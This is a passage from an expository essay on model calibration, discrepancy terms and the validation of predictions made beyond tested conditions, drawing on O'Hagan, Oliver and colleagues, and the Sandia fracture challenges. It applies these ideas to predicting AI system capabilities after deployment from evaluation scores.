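Suppose first that the researchers leave out the discrepancy term, as people often do. They take measurements spread evenly between x = 0.1 and x = 4, fit the line, and use it to predict the work at x = 6, where the true value is 3.0. The estimates of β below are O'Hagan's, and each prediction is 6 times the estimate.

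| Observations | Estimated β (standard deviation) | Prediction at x = 6 (standard deviation) | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 (0.029) | 3.37 (0.17) | 2.1 standard deviations |
| 31 | 0.570 (0.017) | 3.42 (0.10) | 4.1 standard deviations |
| 91 | 0.571 (0.012) | 3.43 (0.07) | 5.9 standard deviations |

Increasing the number of observations from 11 to 91 barely changes the prediction, but it shrinks the error bar by more than half. The true value is just outside a 95 percent interval with 11 observations and looks almost impossible with 91. With unlimited data, the researchers would be certain of the wrong answer, 3.39.

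The researchers can look for warning signs inside the tested range. One is that the best-fitting β depends on where they measure, which wouldn't happen with a real physical constant. With unlimited data it would be 0.605 for efforts between 0.1 and 2, 0.565 between 0.1 and 4, and 0.529 between 2 and 6. The errors also form a pattern. With β at 0.565, the line is about 0.05 too low at x = 1 and x = 2, almost exactly right at x = 3, and 0.09 too high at x = 4. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding a discrepancy term when the errors left after calibration vary smoothly with the conditions, as they do here. But noise can hide the pattern, and O'Hagan points out that even for this machine, seeing any curvature takes a lot of data.

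The error can be much larger when estimating a peak that nobody has reached yet. In O'Hagan's second example, an object in a hot medium warms up and then cools as the medium cools. The model, θ₁t × exp(−θ₂t), where t is time, has roughly the right shape, but real cooling isn't exponential. The task is to estimate how hot the object gets, using 91 measurements in each case.

| Measurements between | Estimated peak temperature (standard deviation) | Estimated time of peak (standard deviation) |
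|---|---|---|
| t = 0.1 and 1 | 19.42 (1.55) | 5.00 (0.47) |
| t = 0.2 and 2 | 14.75 (0.38) | 3.61 (0.13) |
| t = 0.4 and 4 | 11.85 (0.08) | 2.52 (0.04) |
| True value | 12.17 | 2.24 |

Researchers who stop measuring at t = 1 predict a peak that is 60 percent too high and more than twice as late as the true one. Measuring further along the curve helps far more than repeating the early measurements. But even the measurements in the last row, which include the peak, give a temperature four standard deviations from the true value.

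### What changes when the discrepancy is in the model

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan then gave the simple machine a discrepancy term with a Gaussian process prior. At x = 1.5, inside the tested range, the predictions were good and improved with more data. At x = 6, more data made no difference, because all the data came from below x = 4. O'Hagan calls the prediction at x = 6 acceptable but says predictions get worse further out, and that the intervals, though wide, may not be wide enough.

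The estimate of β did not recover to the true value of 0.65 either. Its error bar did improve, becoming much wider and no longer shrinking around the wrong value. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (Li and Xiong, 2022) lists average estimates of 0.535 with 31 observations and 0.533 with 61, both further from the truth than the estimate from the plain straight line.

This happens because the data can't separate θ from δ. Pick any value of θ at all, and define the discrepancy as whatever is left over:

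δ(x) = reality(x) − η(x, θ)

The two now add up to reality exactly. Statisticians call such a model non-identifiable, meaning that different parameter values imply the same observations. Even with unlimited measurements, the researchers would learn the real curve perfectly within the tested range but still not know θ.

Three values of β illustrate how this affects a prediction. Each fits the machine perfectly up to x = 4 when combined with its own discrepancy.

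| β | δ at x = 2 | δ at x = 4 | Total at x = 4 | Prediction at x = 6 if δ returns to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 2.17 | 3.00 |
| 0.565 | 0.05 | −0.09 | 2.17 | 3.39 |
| 0.65 | −0.12 | −0.43 | 2.17 | 3.90 |

The last column matters because a Gaussian process with mean zero returns to zero far from the data, so the prediction there is just the calibrated simulation with an error bar of about τ added. The true efficiency, 0.65, gives the worst prediction in the table because the real discrepancy at x = 6 is −0.90 and the prediction leaves it out. The most inaccurate β gives the right answer by luck. To extrapolate reliably, researchers need to know both the true parameter and how the discrepancy behaves where they have no data.

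Wu, Kozlowski and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Uncertainty Quantification using the Modular Bayesian Approach based on Gaussian Process*, raise the same concern about nuclear safety calculations. They call it questionable to apply a fitted discrepancy δ outside the conditions that produced it, because adding a large correction where the true one is zero introduces a new error. They instead use measurements from a second set of conditions, the validation domain. They run the code there with its standard parameter values, fit a Gaussian process to the errors, and use the result to correct the calibration. They then predict with the calibrated code alone. This avoids extrapolating δ to the validation domain, but only because measurements already exist there. The final check reuses those measurements, so it isn't an independent test.

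### Knowing the shape of the discrepancy

Prior knowledge can help where extra data can't. An engineer who understands the machine knows that friction losses are negligible at very low effort and grow with effort. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan wrote this into the prior as four conditions: the discrepancy and its slope are both zero at x = 0, and the slope is negative at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5.

The first two conditions make it possible to estimate β from measurements at low effort, because if the discrepancy is flat at the origin, the slope of the real curve there must be β. The average estimate rose to 0.641 with 31 observations and 0.638 with 61, close to the true value of 0.65.

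All four conditions concern the curve between 0 and 1.5, so they don't determine the size of the loss at x = 6. O'Hagan concludes that learning physical parameters requires good prior knowledge of the discrepancy within the range of the data, and that extrapolation also requires good prior knowledge of it outside that range, which he describes as "seriously challenging". The straight-line model and the assumption that friction gets worse together rule out a prediction above 3.9, but an engineer would have to know more about friction to tell whether the answer is 3.0 or 3.4.

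### When the predictions are reliable

The framework has a good defence for predictions inside the tested range. Tuo and Wu prove that its predictions there converge on the truth even though its parameter estimates may not. For measurements without noise, their bound has the form

largest prediction error ≤ C × h^ν × S

Here h is the fill distance, the distance from the worst-covered point in the region to its nearest measurement. ν describes how smooth the Gaussian process is, S measures the size and roughness of the gap between simulation and reality, and C is a constant. The bound holds for every permitted value of θ, because the discrepancy term compensates for whichever value one picks. The rate also doesn't depend on the prior for θ. The paper proves convergence for noisy measurements too.

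The same theorem does not help at x = 6 because of the fill distance. With eleven evenly spaced measurements between 0.1 and 4, every point in that range is within 0.2 of a measurement, and with 91 this distance falls to about 0.02. If the region includes x = 6, the fill distance stays at 2 however many measurements the researchers add below x = 4. The theorem also requires the gap to be smooth, so a sudden change between two measurements, such as a part of the machine breaking, would violate that condition even inside the range.

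### Making the parameter identifiable

Several statisticians have made θ identifiable by adding a rule that selects one value. Tuo and Wu, for example, defined the "true" θ as the value that brings the simulation closest to reality on average across the tested region. For the simple machine this gives about 0.566, the value the straight-line fit was already approaching. But this value isn't the machine's efficiency, and the prediction at x = 6 is as wrong as before.

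Matthew Plumlee's alternative (2017) requires orthogonality, which means the discrepancy may not contain any component that a small change in θ could have produced. In the simple machine, a small change in β tilts the line, so the discrepancy may not contain any overall tilt. If all efforts in the tested range are weighted equally, this condition again gives a value of about 0.566. The condition separates θ from δ clearly, but it is false here because the real friction does tilt the curve.

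*A Frequentist Approach to Computer Model Calibration* (2014) also offers an identifiable method, but it doesn't aim to recover physical parameters unless the discrepancy is negligible. For extrapolation, it repeats Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan's requirement that the parameters θ and the discrepancy δ both have a clear meaning and that accurate prior information about them is available.

Li and Xiong tried to recover the true parameter by splitting the gap in two. One part, the intrinsic discrepancy, remains when the parameter is right. The other part comes from using a wrong parameter, and grows in proportion to the error. To separate them, the researcher must fix the average of the intrinsic discrepancy over some region in advance. The choice of average then determines the answer for the simple machine:

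| Assumption about the intrinsic discrepancy | Estimated β |
|---|---|
| Averages zero between x = 0.2 and x = 4 | 0.574 |
| Averages zero between x = 0.2 and x = 1 | 0.629 |
| Has its true average between x = 0.2 and x = 4 | 0.650 |

The second assumption is nearly true, because friction is small at low effort, and it gives a fairly good estimate of β. The third gives a perfect estimate, but the researchers had to calculate the average from the real curve, which nobody would have in practice. A more accurate assumption therefore gives a better estimate. Multiplying the three estimates by 6 gives 3.44, 3.77 and 3.90, so a more accurate β makes the prediction at x = 6 worse unless the prediction also accounts for the discrepancy between model and reality.

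### A claim of reliable extrapolation

Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, reported a method that does predict well outside the data. (Xiong worked on both papers, but with a different Li.) They write the gap as

gap(x, θ) = α(x) + b(x)(θ − θ₀) + (θ − θ₀)² ω(x, θ)

where θ₀ is the true parameter. α is the intrinsic discrepancy, b describes the effect of a small error in the parameter, and the new third term allows for effects that aren't proportional to the error. α, b and ω all have Gaussian process priors.

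The method needs extra assumptions to make θ₀ identifiable. The researcher chooses as many regions of the tested range as there are parameters and fixes the average of α over each region in advance, with zero as the default. The third term must average zero over the same regions. The average effects of b must also be distinct enough to tell the parameters apart, which for a single parameter means that b must not average zero. The requirement on α is the most important. With the default, it amounts to assuming that the simulation would be right on average in each chosen region if its parameters were right.

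The first simulated example was built so that this assumption holds. The true parameter value was 2.5, and the method's estimates were typically off by about 0.01, compared with about 0.5 for Kennedy and O'Hagan's method. After fitting on the range from 0 to 1, it also stayed closer to the true curve between −1 and 2 than the method that minimises average distance. Li and Xiong used a different example to test what happens when the assumed average is wrong. The method's estimates stayed close to the truth, while those of the 2022 version changed a lot.

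These simulations are an easier test than they appear, because the true parameter is always exactly in the middle of the range that the method searches. Any tendency to favour the middle would therefore look like accuracy. In the first example, the typical error was also about the same with 11 observations as with 61, though more observations should reduce the error if the method is estimating the parameter from them. Repeating the simulations with the true value off-centre would show whether the method is using the data or favouring the middle.

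The first example is also easier to extrapolate because its discrepancy is a wave that keeps crossing zero, so the simulation with the right parameter stays fairly close to reality at any distance. But friction in the simple machine keeps growing. Even a method that found the efficiency perfectly would predict about 3.9 at x = 6 if it let α return to its average of zero.

The paper's test on real equipment is better evidence. Heat reduces the reflectance of mirrors used to make advanced computer chips, and high-temperature experiments are costly and can damage the samples. Li and Xiong had 100 measurements from a Chinese lithography company, taken between 250 and 500 degrees. They fitted five methods to the results up to 400 degrees and used them to predict the rest.

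| Method | Typical error in reflectance | Results inside the 90 percent intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Xiong, 2026 | 0.011 | 100% |
| Plumlee's orthogonal discrepancy | 0.023 | 60% |
| The 2026 method without its third term | 0.028 | 100% |
| Kennedy and O’Hagan | 0.030 | 97.5% |
| A method based on minimum average distance | 0.113 | 0% |

The new method's typical error was less than half that of the next most accurate method. The original framework was less accurate, but its intervals contained 97.5 percent of the new results. The method in the last row had produced a stable, narrow estimate of the parameters, but its intervals contained none of the new results, so confidence after calibration did not indicate accuracy beyond 400 degrees.

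This result comes from only one dataset, which the researchers modified for confidentiality before publication, and one way of dividing it. The simulation also contained a formula for how heat degrades the mirrors, which evidently remained useful up to 500 degrees. Extrapolation can succeed when the simulation captures the main process and its discrepancy stays small, but the data up to 400 degrees could not have shown that both conditions would hold at 500. Li and Xiong know that they did because they had the high-temperature measurements.

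### What an AI evaluator would need

In Kennedy and O'Hagan's equation, z would be what people achieve with a released AI system, and η would be the prediction rule's estimate of that achievement, given the test scores. The discrepancy is the difference that remains when the rule's parameters have their best values. To estimate it, an evaluator needs a rule that produces a number, because a category such as "not Critical" can't be subtracted from an outcome. The evaluator also needs pairs of test-based predictions and observed deployment outcomes, with each pair covering the same system and the same quantity.

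A single pair of test and deployment results isn't enough to show how the two are related. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system completes 40 percent of a set of tasks in testing and that skilled users later complete 60 percent of similar tasks with it. Deployment might multiply success by 1.5 or add 20 percentage points. Running the test another thousand times would estimate the 40 percent more precisely but wouldn't distinguish between these explanations. A second pair from a setting with a test score of 20 percent would help, because deployment success would be 30 percent under the first explanation and 40 percent under the second. More complicated explanations would fit both pairs, so the evaluator needs results from several settings, with a record of the token budget, tools, users and task length in each.

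The settings also need to approach the conditions being predicted. Fifty pairs from short tasks with small budgets would leave a month-long project as far from the data as x = 6 is from the machine's measurements. A useful check, suggested by the mirror experiment, is to fit the rule on the easier settings, hold out the most demanding ones, and see whether the rule's intervals contain the held-out results.

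Evaluators can collect similar data before release by using a test with more generous limits as a stand-in for deployment. For example, the AI Security Institute's estimates of the length of cyber task a model could manage differed by about 12 hours between two token budgets. For a prediction rule that ignored budget, that difference would be the discrepancy at the larger budget. This comparison measures the gap for only one condition, and both results still come from tests.

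Results from earlier AI systems could add more pairs if the discrepancy is similar from one system to the next. *Learning Physics between Digital Twins with Low-Fidelity Models and Physics-Informed Gaussian Processes* (2022) studies this kind of pooling across computer models of several individuals. In a toy example, assuming the same discrepancy for every individual reduced the uncertainty about the physical parameters by 54 percent. Modeling a separate discrepancy for each individual, while still sharing information between them, reduced it by 70 percent on average. The second approach seems to suit AI better, since newer models usually gain more from large budgets than older ones did. It would still give wrong estimates if a new system differed from earlier ones in a way that they had not differed from one another.

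Evaluators know the direction of the discrepancy but not its size, like the engineer who knows only that friction gets worse. Test results are a lower bound on a model's maximum capability, so a rule that takes them at face value can underestimate that capability but not overestimate it.

For the worst outcomes, collecting paired results from evaluation and deployment would mean letting a catastrophe happen. Evaluators would instead have to estimate the discrepancy on tasks that are safe to observe and assume that it is similar for dangerous tasks, which is another extrapolation.

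## When physical theory justifies predicting beyond the data

Engineers sometimes have to predict a quantity that nobody has measured, such as how fast a spacecraft's heat shield will wear away on a route that no spacecraft has flown. They have no past outcomes from which to estimate their model's error. They may still be able to justify the prediction if a well-established physical theory holds both in the tests and in the situation they care about. The justification also depends largely on where in the model they correct for its errors.

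### Two ways to correct the same model

The falling balls give a simple example. A model with gravity but no air resistance predicts drop times that are too short, especially for light balls. The National Research Council describes two ways to repair it. One is to add a correction to the model's answer:

drop time = simulated drop time + α × height

where α depends on the ball's radius and density. The other is to put air resistance into the equation of motion, so that it slows the ball at every moment of the fall.

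We could hardly distinguish these repairs using measurements from the 60-metre tower. For a softball with a friction coefficient of 0.5, we can choose α so that both methods give the same time from 60 metres. For any lower height, their answers then differ by less than a tenth of a second, about the accuracy of the measurements. From 100 metres, the added correction gives 5.2 seconds and the air resistance equation gives 5.4. From 300 metres, they give about 10 seconds and about 12.

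The answers differ because air resistance stops the ball from accelerating once it reaches about 29 metres per second. With the added correction, the ball would still be speeding up as it passed 300 metres at about 50 metres per second. The Council's general rule is that a correction better grounded in physics usually applies more broadly.

### Putting the error where it arises

In the softball example, the researchers had at least measured drop times before. Oliver and colleagues consider a harder case, in which the quantity of interest, q, is of a different kind from the observed quantity, y. If engineers follow Kennedy and O'Hagan and add a discrepancy to each output, they get

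y = model's value for y + δ₁

q = model's value for q + δ₂

The engineers can estimate δ₁ from observations of y, but they have no data for estimating δ₂. They can't reuse δ₁, because it might be an error in position when they need the error in speed. They could guess δ₂ from experience, but they couldn't test the guess, and Oliver and colleagues consider an untested correction unfit for prediction.

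Their solution relies on the way engineers usually build physical models. The foundation is a theory that nobody seriously doubts for the purpose at hand, such as the conservation of energy. The theory needs some ingredient that it does not supply, for example the force of air resistance on a ball. Engineers fill the gap with an embedded model, a less reliable component such as an empirical formula. In symbols:

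- R(u, f; r) = 0 is the trusted theory. It determines u, the state of the system, for example where the ball is and how fast it is moving. The scenario is r, and f is the missing ingredient.
- f ≈ F(u; s, θ) is the embedded model. It has its own parameters θ and its own scenario variables s.
- y = Y(u, f; r) and q = Q(u, f; r) give the observed quantity and the quantity of interest.

If the theory is right, any error in the outputs must come from F. So Oliver and colleagues put the discrepancy there, as an uncertain term e:

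R(u, F + e; r) = 0

y = Y(u, F + e; r)

q = Q(u, F + e; r)

The same e now appears in all three equations. Observations of y provide information about e, and the theory determines what e implies for q, so a separate δ₂ is unnecessary.

This arrangement also changes what counts as extrapolation. The scenario for a whole building includes its shape and the loads on it, but the embedded model for the stress inside a steel beam depends only on local conditions, such as how far the steel has stretched and how warm it is. Engineers can therefore predict how a new building will respond, as long as no piece of steel stretches further or gets hotter than the pieces they have tested. An earlier report, *Validating the Prediction of Unobserved Quantities* (Moser, Terejanu and colleagues, 2012), describes this as extrapolating the reliable theory while keeping each embedded model within its calibrated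 and tested range.

The rule about staying in range is essential, because moving the discrepancy inside the model does not make it reliable everywhere. According to the National Research Council, an embedded discrepancy can still compensate for a wrong parameter value, as it did in the machine with friction, and will extrapolate well only with luck. The meaning of "in range" is also not always clear. A standard formula for the speed of a chemical reaction has temperature as its only scenario variable, so engineers only need to compare temperatures. For common models of turbulence, Moser and colleagues say, nobody has settled which variables to compare.

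### Calibration, validation and predictive assessment

The first two steps of Oliver and colleagues' three-step process are calibration and validation. Calibration uses Bayes' rule to estimate the parameters of the embedded model and its error term together. Validation then checks whether every observation, including those used for calibration, is a plausible result of the model with all its uncertainties. Ordinary validation requires a decision about how large a mismatch to tolerate. Here, a mismatch of any size is acceptable only if the model's stated uncertainty covers it.

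They measure an observation's plausibility as the probability, according to the model, of a less likely result. They measure likelihood against a reference distribution so that the answer doesn't depend on whether someone records, say, a vibration's frequency or period. If the plausibility falls below a limit such as 0.05 or 0.01, they treat the observation as evidence against the model.

Passing validation means only that a model has not yet been rejected. In the third step, predictive assessment, engineers judge whether the tests were relevant and demanding enough to support this particular prediction. They check whether each embedded model stays within its domain of applicability. They also vary each part of the model to see whether the prediction depends on something that barely affects the observations.

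When a prediction depends strongly on a parameter but no test result does, the tests don't support the value used for that parameter. This isn't a problem if the parameter is the speed of light, which physicists know from other evidence. But if it is the rate of a poorly understood chemical reaction, the prediction is unreliable no matter how well the model did in validation.

Finally, someone has to judge whether the prediction's uncertainty is small enough for the decision it informs. Otherwise, a modeller could pass validation by making the error term so large that any observation would be plausible.

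### A mass, a spring and a damper

Oliver and colleagues demonstrated the process on a simulated system, so they could compare the prediction with the truth. A mass is attached to a spring and to a damper, a device that resists motion, like the one that stops a door from slamming. The trusted theory is Newton's second law, and the embedded models are simple formulas for the two forces:

mass × acceleration = −k × position − c × velocity

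Someone pulls the mass 4 units to one side and releases it. The engineers have eight position measurements for a mass of 1 and eight for a mass of 2, each with an error of about 0.01. They want to predict the maximum velocity of a mass of 5, but nobody has tested a mass that heavy or measured a velocity.

In the simulated truth, the spring formula is right and the damper formula is wrong. The fluid in the damper gets thinner as it warms up, so c is not a constant. It is

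c = exp(20 ÷ T − 1)

where T is the fluid's temperature and the surroundings are at 20. This makes c equal to 1 in a cold damper and 0.82 at a temperature of 25. The damper's own motion heats it, so c changes during every run.

The paper compares three groups of engineers, who differ in what they know about the damper.

| What the engineers believe | How they model c | Plausibility of the worst-fitting observation | Can they predict for mass 5? |
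|---|---|---|---|
| The damper formula is right | One unknown constant | One in a million or less | No |
| The formula is wrong, for unknown reasons | A spread of values | About 0.4 | No |
| The formula is wrong because the damper heats up | The same spread of values | About 0.4 | Yes |

The engineers who trust the formula calibrate it on mass 1 and get narrow estimates, with k at about 2.95 and c at about 0.8. The model then fails validation on that same data, though the misses are small in absolute terms. A plausibility of one in a million corresponds to a miss of about five standard deviations, which here is only about 0.05 on a swing that starts at 4.

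The rejected model would have made a good prediction. With those values of k and c, the formula gives a maximum velocity of about 2.64 for mass 5, and the true equations give about 2.61. But the engineers had assumed that the model would differ from the data only by measurement noise, and the differences were larger than noise could explain. With no explanation for the extra error, they could not have known whether it would be 1 percent or 50 percent at mass 5.

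Failures like this are common. Moser and colleagues report that the models their research centre rejected had most often failed to match the data used to calibrate them. In one test of a turbulence model, most of the errors in predicted density fell outside the calibrated model's two-standard-deviation range.

The engineers who know that the formula is wrong replace the constant c with a probability distribution, and fit both its centre and its width. The width represents how much the damping has to vary to account for the data. All the observations are now plausible under the fitted model, including those for mass 2, which the engineers did not use for calibration. Oliver and colleagues still consider extrapolation unjustified if the engineers cannot explain the error. An unexplained error might shrink, grow or stay the same with a heavier mass, and a good fit at masses 1 and 2 does not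 show which.

The last group uses the same equations and data and gets the same fit, but it also knows that the damper warms when it moves. The average rate at which the damper turns motion into heat is roughly proportional to c × k ÷ mass. A heavier mass should therefore heat the damper less, and c should vary less. If so, the spread of c fitted at mass 1 is wider than necessary for mass 5, which makes the prediction cautious.

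These engineers can test their explanation before relying on it. They refit the spread using only the data for mass 2, and its standard deviation falls from 0.041 to 0.023, as they expected. They then predict the maximum velocity for mass 5, and the true value is within the range that is reasonably likely under the model.

The demonstration is limited because Oliver and colleagues built the system to match the engineers' explanation, and the check compares only two masses. The hypothesis also concerns only the spread of c, but a damper that stays cooler should have a higher average c as well as a smaller spread. This omission mattered little here because the fitted averages for masses 1 and 2 were largely consistent.

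The error term may also be too large. If the model's spread were exactly right, plausibilities would be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and eight independent observations would all exceed 0.4 only about 2 percent of the time. An overly wide range is safer than an overly narrow one, but it makes validation easier to pass.

For AI evaluation, the most important comparison is between the two groups with identical fits. A developer who knows only that a prediction rule matches every test result cannot tell which group they resemble. Only an explanation of the rule's errors, and of how they would change in deployment, could justify relying on the rule there.

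### Many simple tests and a few complex ones

Real systems usually need several embedded models at once. Oliver, Moser and their colleagues developed their method at a research centre that was modelling how a space capsule re-enters the atmosphere at 20 or more times the speed of sound. The quantity of interest was how fast the heat shield wears away when heating peaks. If the shield wears through, the vehicle burns up. Laboratories can't reproduce these conditions, and flight-testing every route would cost too much. The calculation needs embedded models for turbulence, heat radiation, the chemistry of hot air, the chemistry at the shield's surface and the response of the shield material.

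Engineers arrange the evidence for such a system in a validation pyramid. The base consists of many cheap experiments that each test one embedded model, such as a model of turbulence. The middle levels have fewer, more expensive experiments in which several processes interact, and the top has rare tests of the complete system. The plentiful data at the base are best for calibration because engineers can tell which embedded model caused an error. Data from the upper levels are scarcer and noisier, but they can reveal problems in how the parts interact, or a process that nobody had thought of.

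The quantity of interest usually doesn't exist in the simple experiments. A turbulence test, for example, has no heat shield to wear away. The engineers in Austin therefore chose a surrogate quantity for each experiment. For turbulence, they chose the flow of heat into the wall, which drives the wear. Checking a model on the surrogate is more informative than checking it on whatever is easiest to measure.

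Tests at every level of a pyramid can still miss the same error. Suppose that a material's strength depends on temperature and the embedded model leaves this out. The tests at the base all take place at room temperature, so the omission doesn't affect their results. The tests near the top take place at high temperatures, but they measure something that hardly depends on the material's strength. The model passes every test, then gives a wrong prediction for a high-temperature scenario where strength matters. Oliver and colleagues therefore want tests close to the prediction scenario to be sensitive to the same embedded models as the prediction. They leave it to people who know the models to judge how close the tests need to be.

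Suites of AI evaluations form a similar pyramid, with many sets of written questions at the base and a few uplift trials near the top. The trials are closer to deployment, but a trial with novices can still fail to measure how much the model could help an expert.

### Comparing separate calibrations

Ivo Babuška and colleagues had earlier connected validation to an unobserved quantity, in work that Oliver and colleagues describe as pioneering. They studied a structure whose stiffness varied from place to place in an unknown way. They expected that they could fit their statistical model of the stiffness to each experiment separately, but the fits might not agree with one another. So they made the final prediction with each fit. If the predictions are nearly the same, the disagreement between the fits doesn't matter for the decision.

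For the machine with friction, calibrating with unlimited data on efforts up to 2 gives a prediction of 3.63 units of work at an effort of 6, while calibrating on efforts up to 4 gives 3.39. The engineer can see from the difference of 0.24 that the choice of data matters. But the true value is 3.0, below both predictions, so the difference doesn't reliably indicate the size of the error.

The method also requires a model flexible enough to fit each experiment on its own. Oliver and colleagues point out that many engineering models can't do this, including the constant damper, which could not fit the data for mass 1 alone. If no calibration fits, comparing calibrations does not show how the remaining misfit affects the prediction.

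An AI evaluator could apply the same idea by fitting a rule for the effect of token budget separately on cybersecurity tasks and on mathematics tasks, then comparing the two rules' predictions for deployment. Disagreement would show that the rule depends on the choice of tasks, but both predictions could be wrong even if they agreed.

### Phenomena missing from the model

All of these methods depend on knowledge from outside the tests. Oliver and colleagues acknowledge that their process may not detect errors in this knowledge. They discuss the case of an unrecognised phenomenon that strongly affects the quantity of interest but hardly affects the observations. The engineers would have no embedded model for it, so they could not check whether the tests were sensitive to it, and the predictive assessment would reveal no problem.

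The National Research Council considers this a particular danger when a prediction goes far beyond the data. Its examples include the movement of pollutants through groundwater over hundreds or thousands of years. Over that time, a process too slow to affect any experiment could determine the result.

*Systematic structural discrepancy assessment for computer models* (Goldstein, Vernon and Cumming, 2025) divides a simulator's error into internal and external discrepancy. Internal discrepancy is the error that modellers can study by experimenting on the simulator. To measure it, they change the program's simplifications, for example by letting a constant drift over time, adding random noise at each step or solving the equations on a finer grid, and record how much the output changes. External discrepancy is the remaining error, including error from processes that scientists have not discovered.

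To assess external discrepancy, Goldstein and colleagues suggest imagining a better simulator and using expert judgement to describe how its output would probably differ from the current one's. In one application, modellers added an imaginary extra compartment to a simple model of Atlantic circulation. The method makes the experts' assumptions explicit, so others can criticise them, but the size of the error bar is still a matter of opinion.

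Some critics conclude that validation is impossible. Naomi Oreskes and colleagues have argued that agreement with observations can never prove a model of a natural system true, because a false model can also agree with them. Moser and colleagues accept the argument but say they aim only to judge whether a model is accurate enough to be useful for a stated purpose. They add that even this usually cannot be shown beyond doubt.

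### How extrapolation has fared in blind tests

A method can look better than it is when its inventors choose the example. Blind exercises are a fairer test because participants make their predictions before they know the answer.

In 2012 Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research organisation, invited engineers to predict how a steel plate would tear. *The Sandia Fracture Challenge* (Boyce, Kramer et al., 2013) reports the results. The plate had a notch and several holes in an arrangement that nobody had studied. Participants received measurements from standard tests on the same steel and had four months to predict the path of the crack, the force at which it would start, and how far the notch would have opened by then. They also had to predict the force and the notch opening when the crack started again after running into a hole. This was a typical composite problem, because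 the mechanics of solid bodies is well established but the formulas for when metal tears are not.

Thirteen teams took part. Their success depended on which part of the problem they were predicting:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| How the plate stretches before it cracks | Most teams did well |
| Force at the first crack | Nearly all teams were within the experimental range |
| Opening at the first crack | Only a few teams were |
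| Force at the second crack | Seven teams were |
| Opening at the second crack | One team was |

Predicting the first force was easier than it sounds. The force was almost constant around the time the crack appeared, so a team could predict it correctly even if it got the timing wrong. The laboratory's measurements of the force also varied widely, so a wide range of predictions would fall within them. One team's predictions of the forces and openings were consistently within the experimental range, but even that team got a long stretch of the curve relating force to opening wrong.

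The plates also differed from one another in a way the teams had not allowed for. In the main laboratory, nine of the ten plates cracked along one path and the tenth cracked along another. Only the tenth had its holes within the permitted 0.05 millimetres of their intended positions relative to the notch. In most of the others, a gap meant to be 1.32 millimetres wide was up to 0.09 millimetres too narrow, and the crack ran through it. Every team predicted one of the two paths, but none had tested in its blind predictions whether varying the dimensions would change the path.

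Sandia held two more challenges, which Kramer, Boyce and colleagues summarise in an overview also called *The Sandia Fracture Challenge*. In 2014, fourteen teams predicted how a titanium alloy would tear at two speeds. This time the organisers supplied the specimens' measured dimensions, not just the drawings, and the predictions generally improved. But the later review found that the models needed to account for heat generated during the faster test, which lasted about a tenth of a second. Leaving out this heat is the same kind of omission as leaving out the heating of the damper.

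The 2016 challenge used 3D-printed steel with internal cavities. All 21 predictions had the right crack path, and two had a force-displacement curve within the experimental range. Predictions of local surface stretching were worse, tending to be too high early on and too low near failure. *The Third Sandia Fracture Challenge* links the better overall results to more mature models and to practices adopted from the earlier rounds. Feedback from real outcomes seems to have helped, although the material and the task also changed between rounds.

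The fracture challenges were tests of physics-based prediction in general, not of Oliver and colleagues' procedure. Few teams in 2014 gave any uncertainty range, so most of their predictions would not have met that procedure's requirements.

An earlier Sandia exercise, a 2006 workshop, concentrated on uncertainty. *Overview of Sandia Validation Challenge Workshop* (Field, 2008) describes its three problems. In each, participants had to extrapolate from simple tests and decide whether a design would meet a safety requirement stated as a probability. *Thermal challenge problem*, by Hills, Dowding and Swiler, reports that every approach to the heat problem led to the conclusion that the design would fail the requirement. But the estimated probabilities differed by a factor of ten. With a slightly different requirement, the same teams could have disagreed about the decision.

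The organisers had generated the data from a hidden "truth model" that they promised never to reveal, so the exercise measured how much experts disagreed, not how accurate they were. The disagreement is still striking because the problems were simpler than real ones, with no measurement or numerical error. In a problem about a loaded frame, the only source of uncertainty was variation in the material, but participants did not know which type of model would best describe that variation (Grigoriu and Field, 2008, *A solution to the static frame validation challenge problem*). A new challenge in 2014 drew five responses, and *Summary of the 2014 Sandia V&V Challenge Workshop* again describes significant differences in approach at every stage.

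The National Research Council reports a more successful case, in which engineers predicted the forces on a car's suspension when it hits a pothole. They drove one vehicle over a test track seven times to estimate the discrepancy between their computer model and the measured forces. They then used that estimate to correct the model's predictions for a new type of vehicle. When they tested the new vehicle on the track, the corrected predictions proved considerably more accurate than the model's alone, though not perfect.

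The engineers applied this correction to the computer model's output, which Oliver and colleagues advise against for unobserved quantities. The correction worked for a quantity the engineers had already measured on a similar vehicle. They had to assume that the discrepancy would carry over to the new vehicle, and they multiplied by it instead of adding it because of what they knew about suspensions. The case suggests that a fitted discrepancy can support a modest extrapolation when the computer model accounts for most of the prediction.

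### Conditions for trusting a prediction

Oliver and colleagues' approach leads to five conditions for predicting beyond the data. A prediction that fails one of them may still be right, as the constant damper prediction would have been, but the tests no longer justify believing it. Engineers can check three of the conditions with calculations and data. The other two, that the theory can be trusted and that no phenomena are missing, depend on knowledge from outside the tests.

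| Condition | How engineers check it | What an AI evaluator would need |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted theory covers both the tests and the prediction | Evidence for the theory from many other settings | A well-supported theory from which both test scores and deployment outcomes follow |
| The weaker parts stay within their tested range | Compare local conditions in the prediction, such as temperature, with those in the tests | Rules for the effects of budget, tools and users, each applied only where someone has measured it |
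| The model represents error at its source | Put the error term in the embedded model and check that all the data are plausible | Doubts about elicitation, for example, that affect the predicted score and the predicted outcome together |
| The tests are sensitive to whatever the prediction depends on | Vary each part of the model and see whether both the test results and the prediction change | Evidence that a system with the dangerous capability would have scored differently |
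| No important phenomenon is missing | Tests of the complete system and outside criticism, neither of which is conclusive | A search for effects that the suite excludes by design, such as cooperation between agents that evaluators meant to isolate |

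## Candidate theories for predicting AI capabilities beyond the tests

The engineers with the mass and the damper could rely on Newton's second law. No comparable law connects an AI system's test scores with what people achieve once they can use it. Researchers have several regularities that might take its place, such as the steady growth in the length of tasks that models can complete. But they learned most of these from data, and such rules have a weakness that physical laws usually don't.

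### Inputs that never varied

Medical researchers use both kinds of rule. *Consensus statement on the credibility assessment of machine learning predictors* (Aldieri, Babarenda Gamage and colleagues, 2025) compares them in a set of statements that 35 specialists supported. A mechanistic model rests on explicit causal knowledge, meaning hypotheses about cause and effect that have survived many attempts to refute them, such as the laws of physics and chemistry. A machine-learning predictor has only implicit causal knowledge. It finds correlations in a large set of examples, and some of those correlations may not reflect causes.

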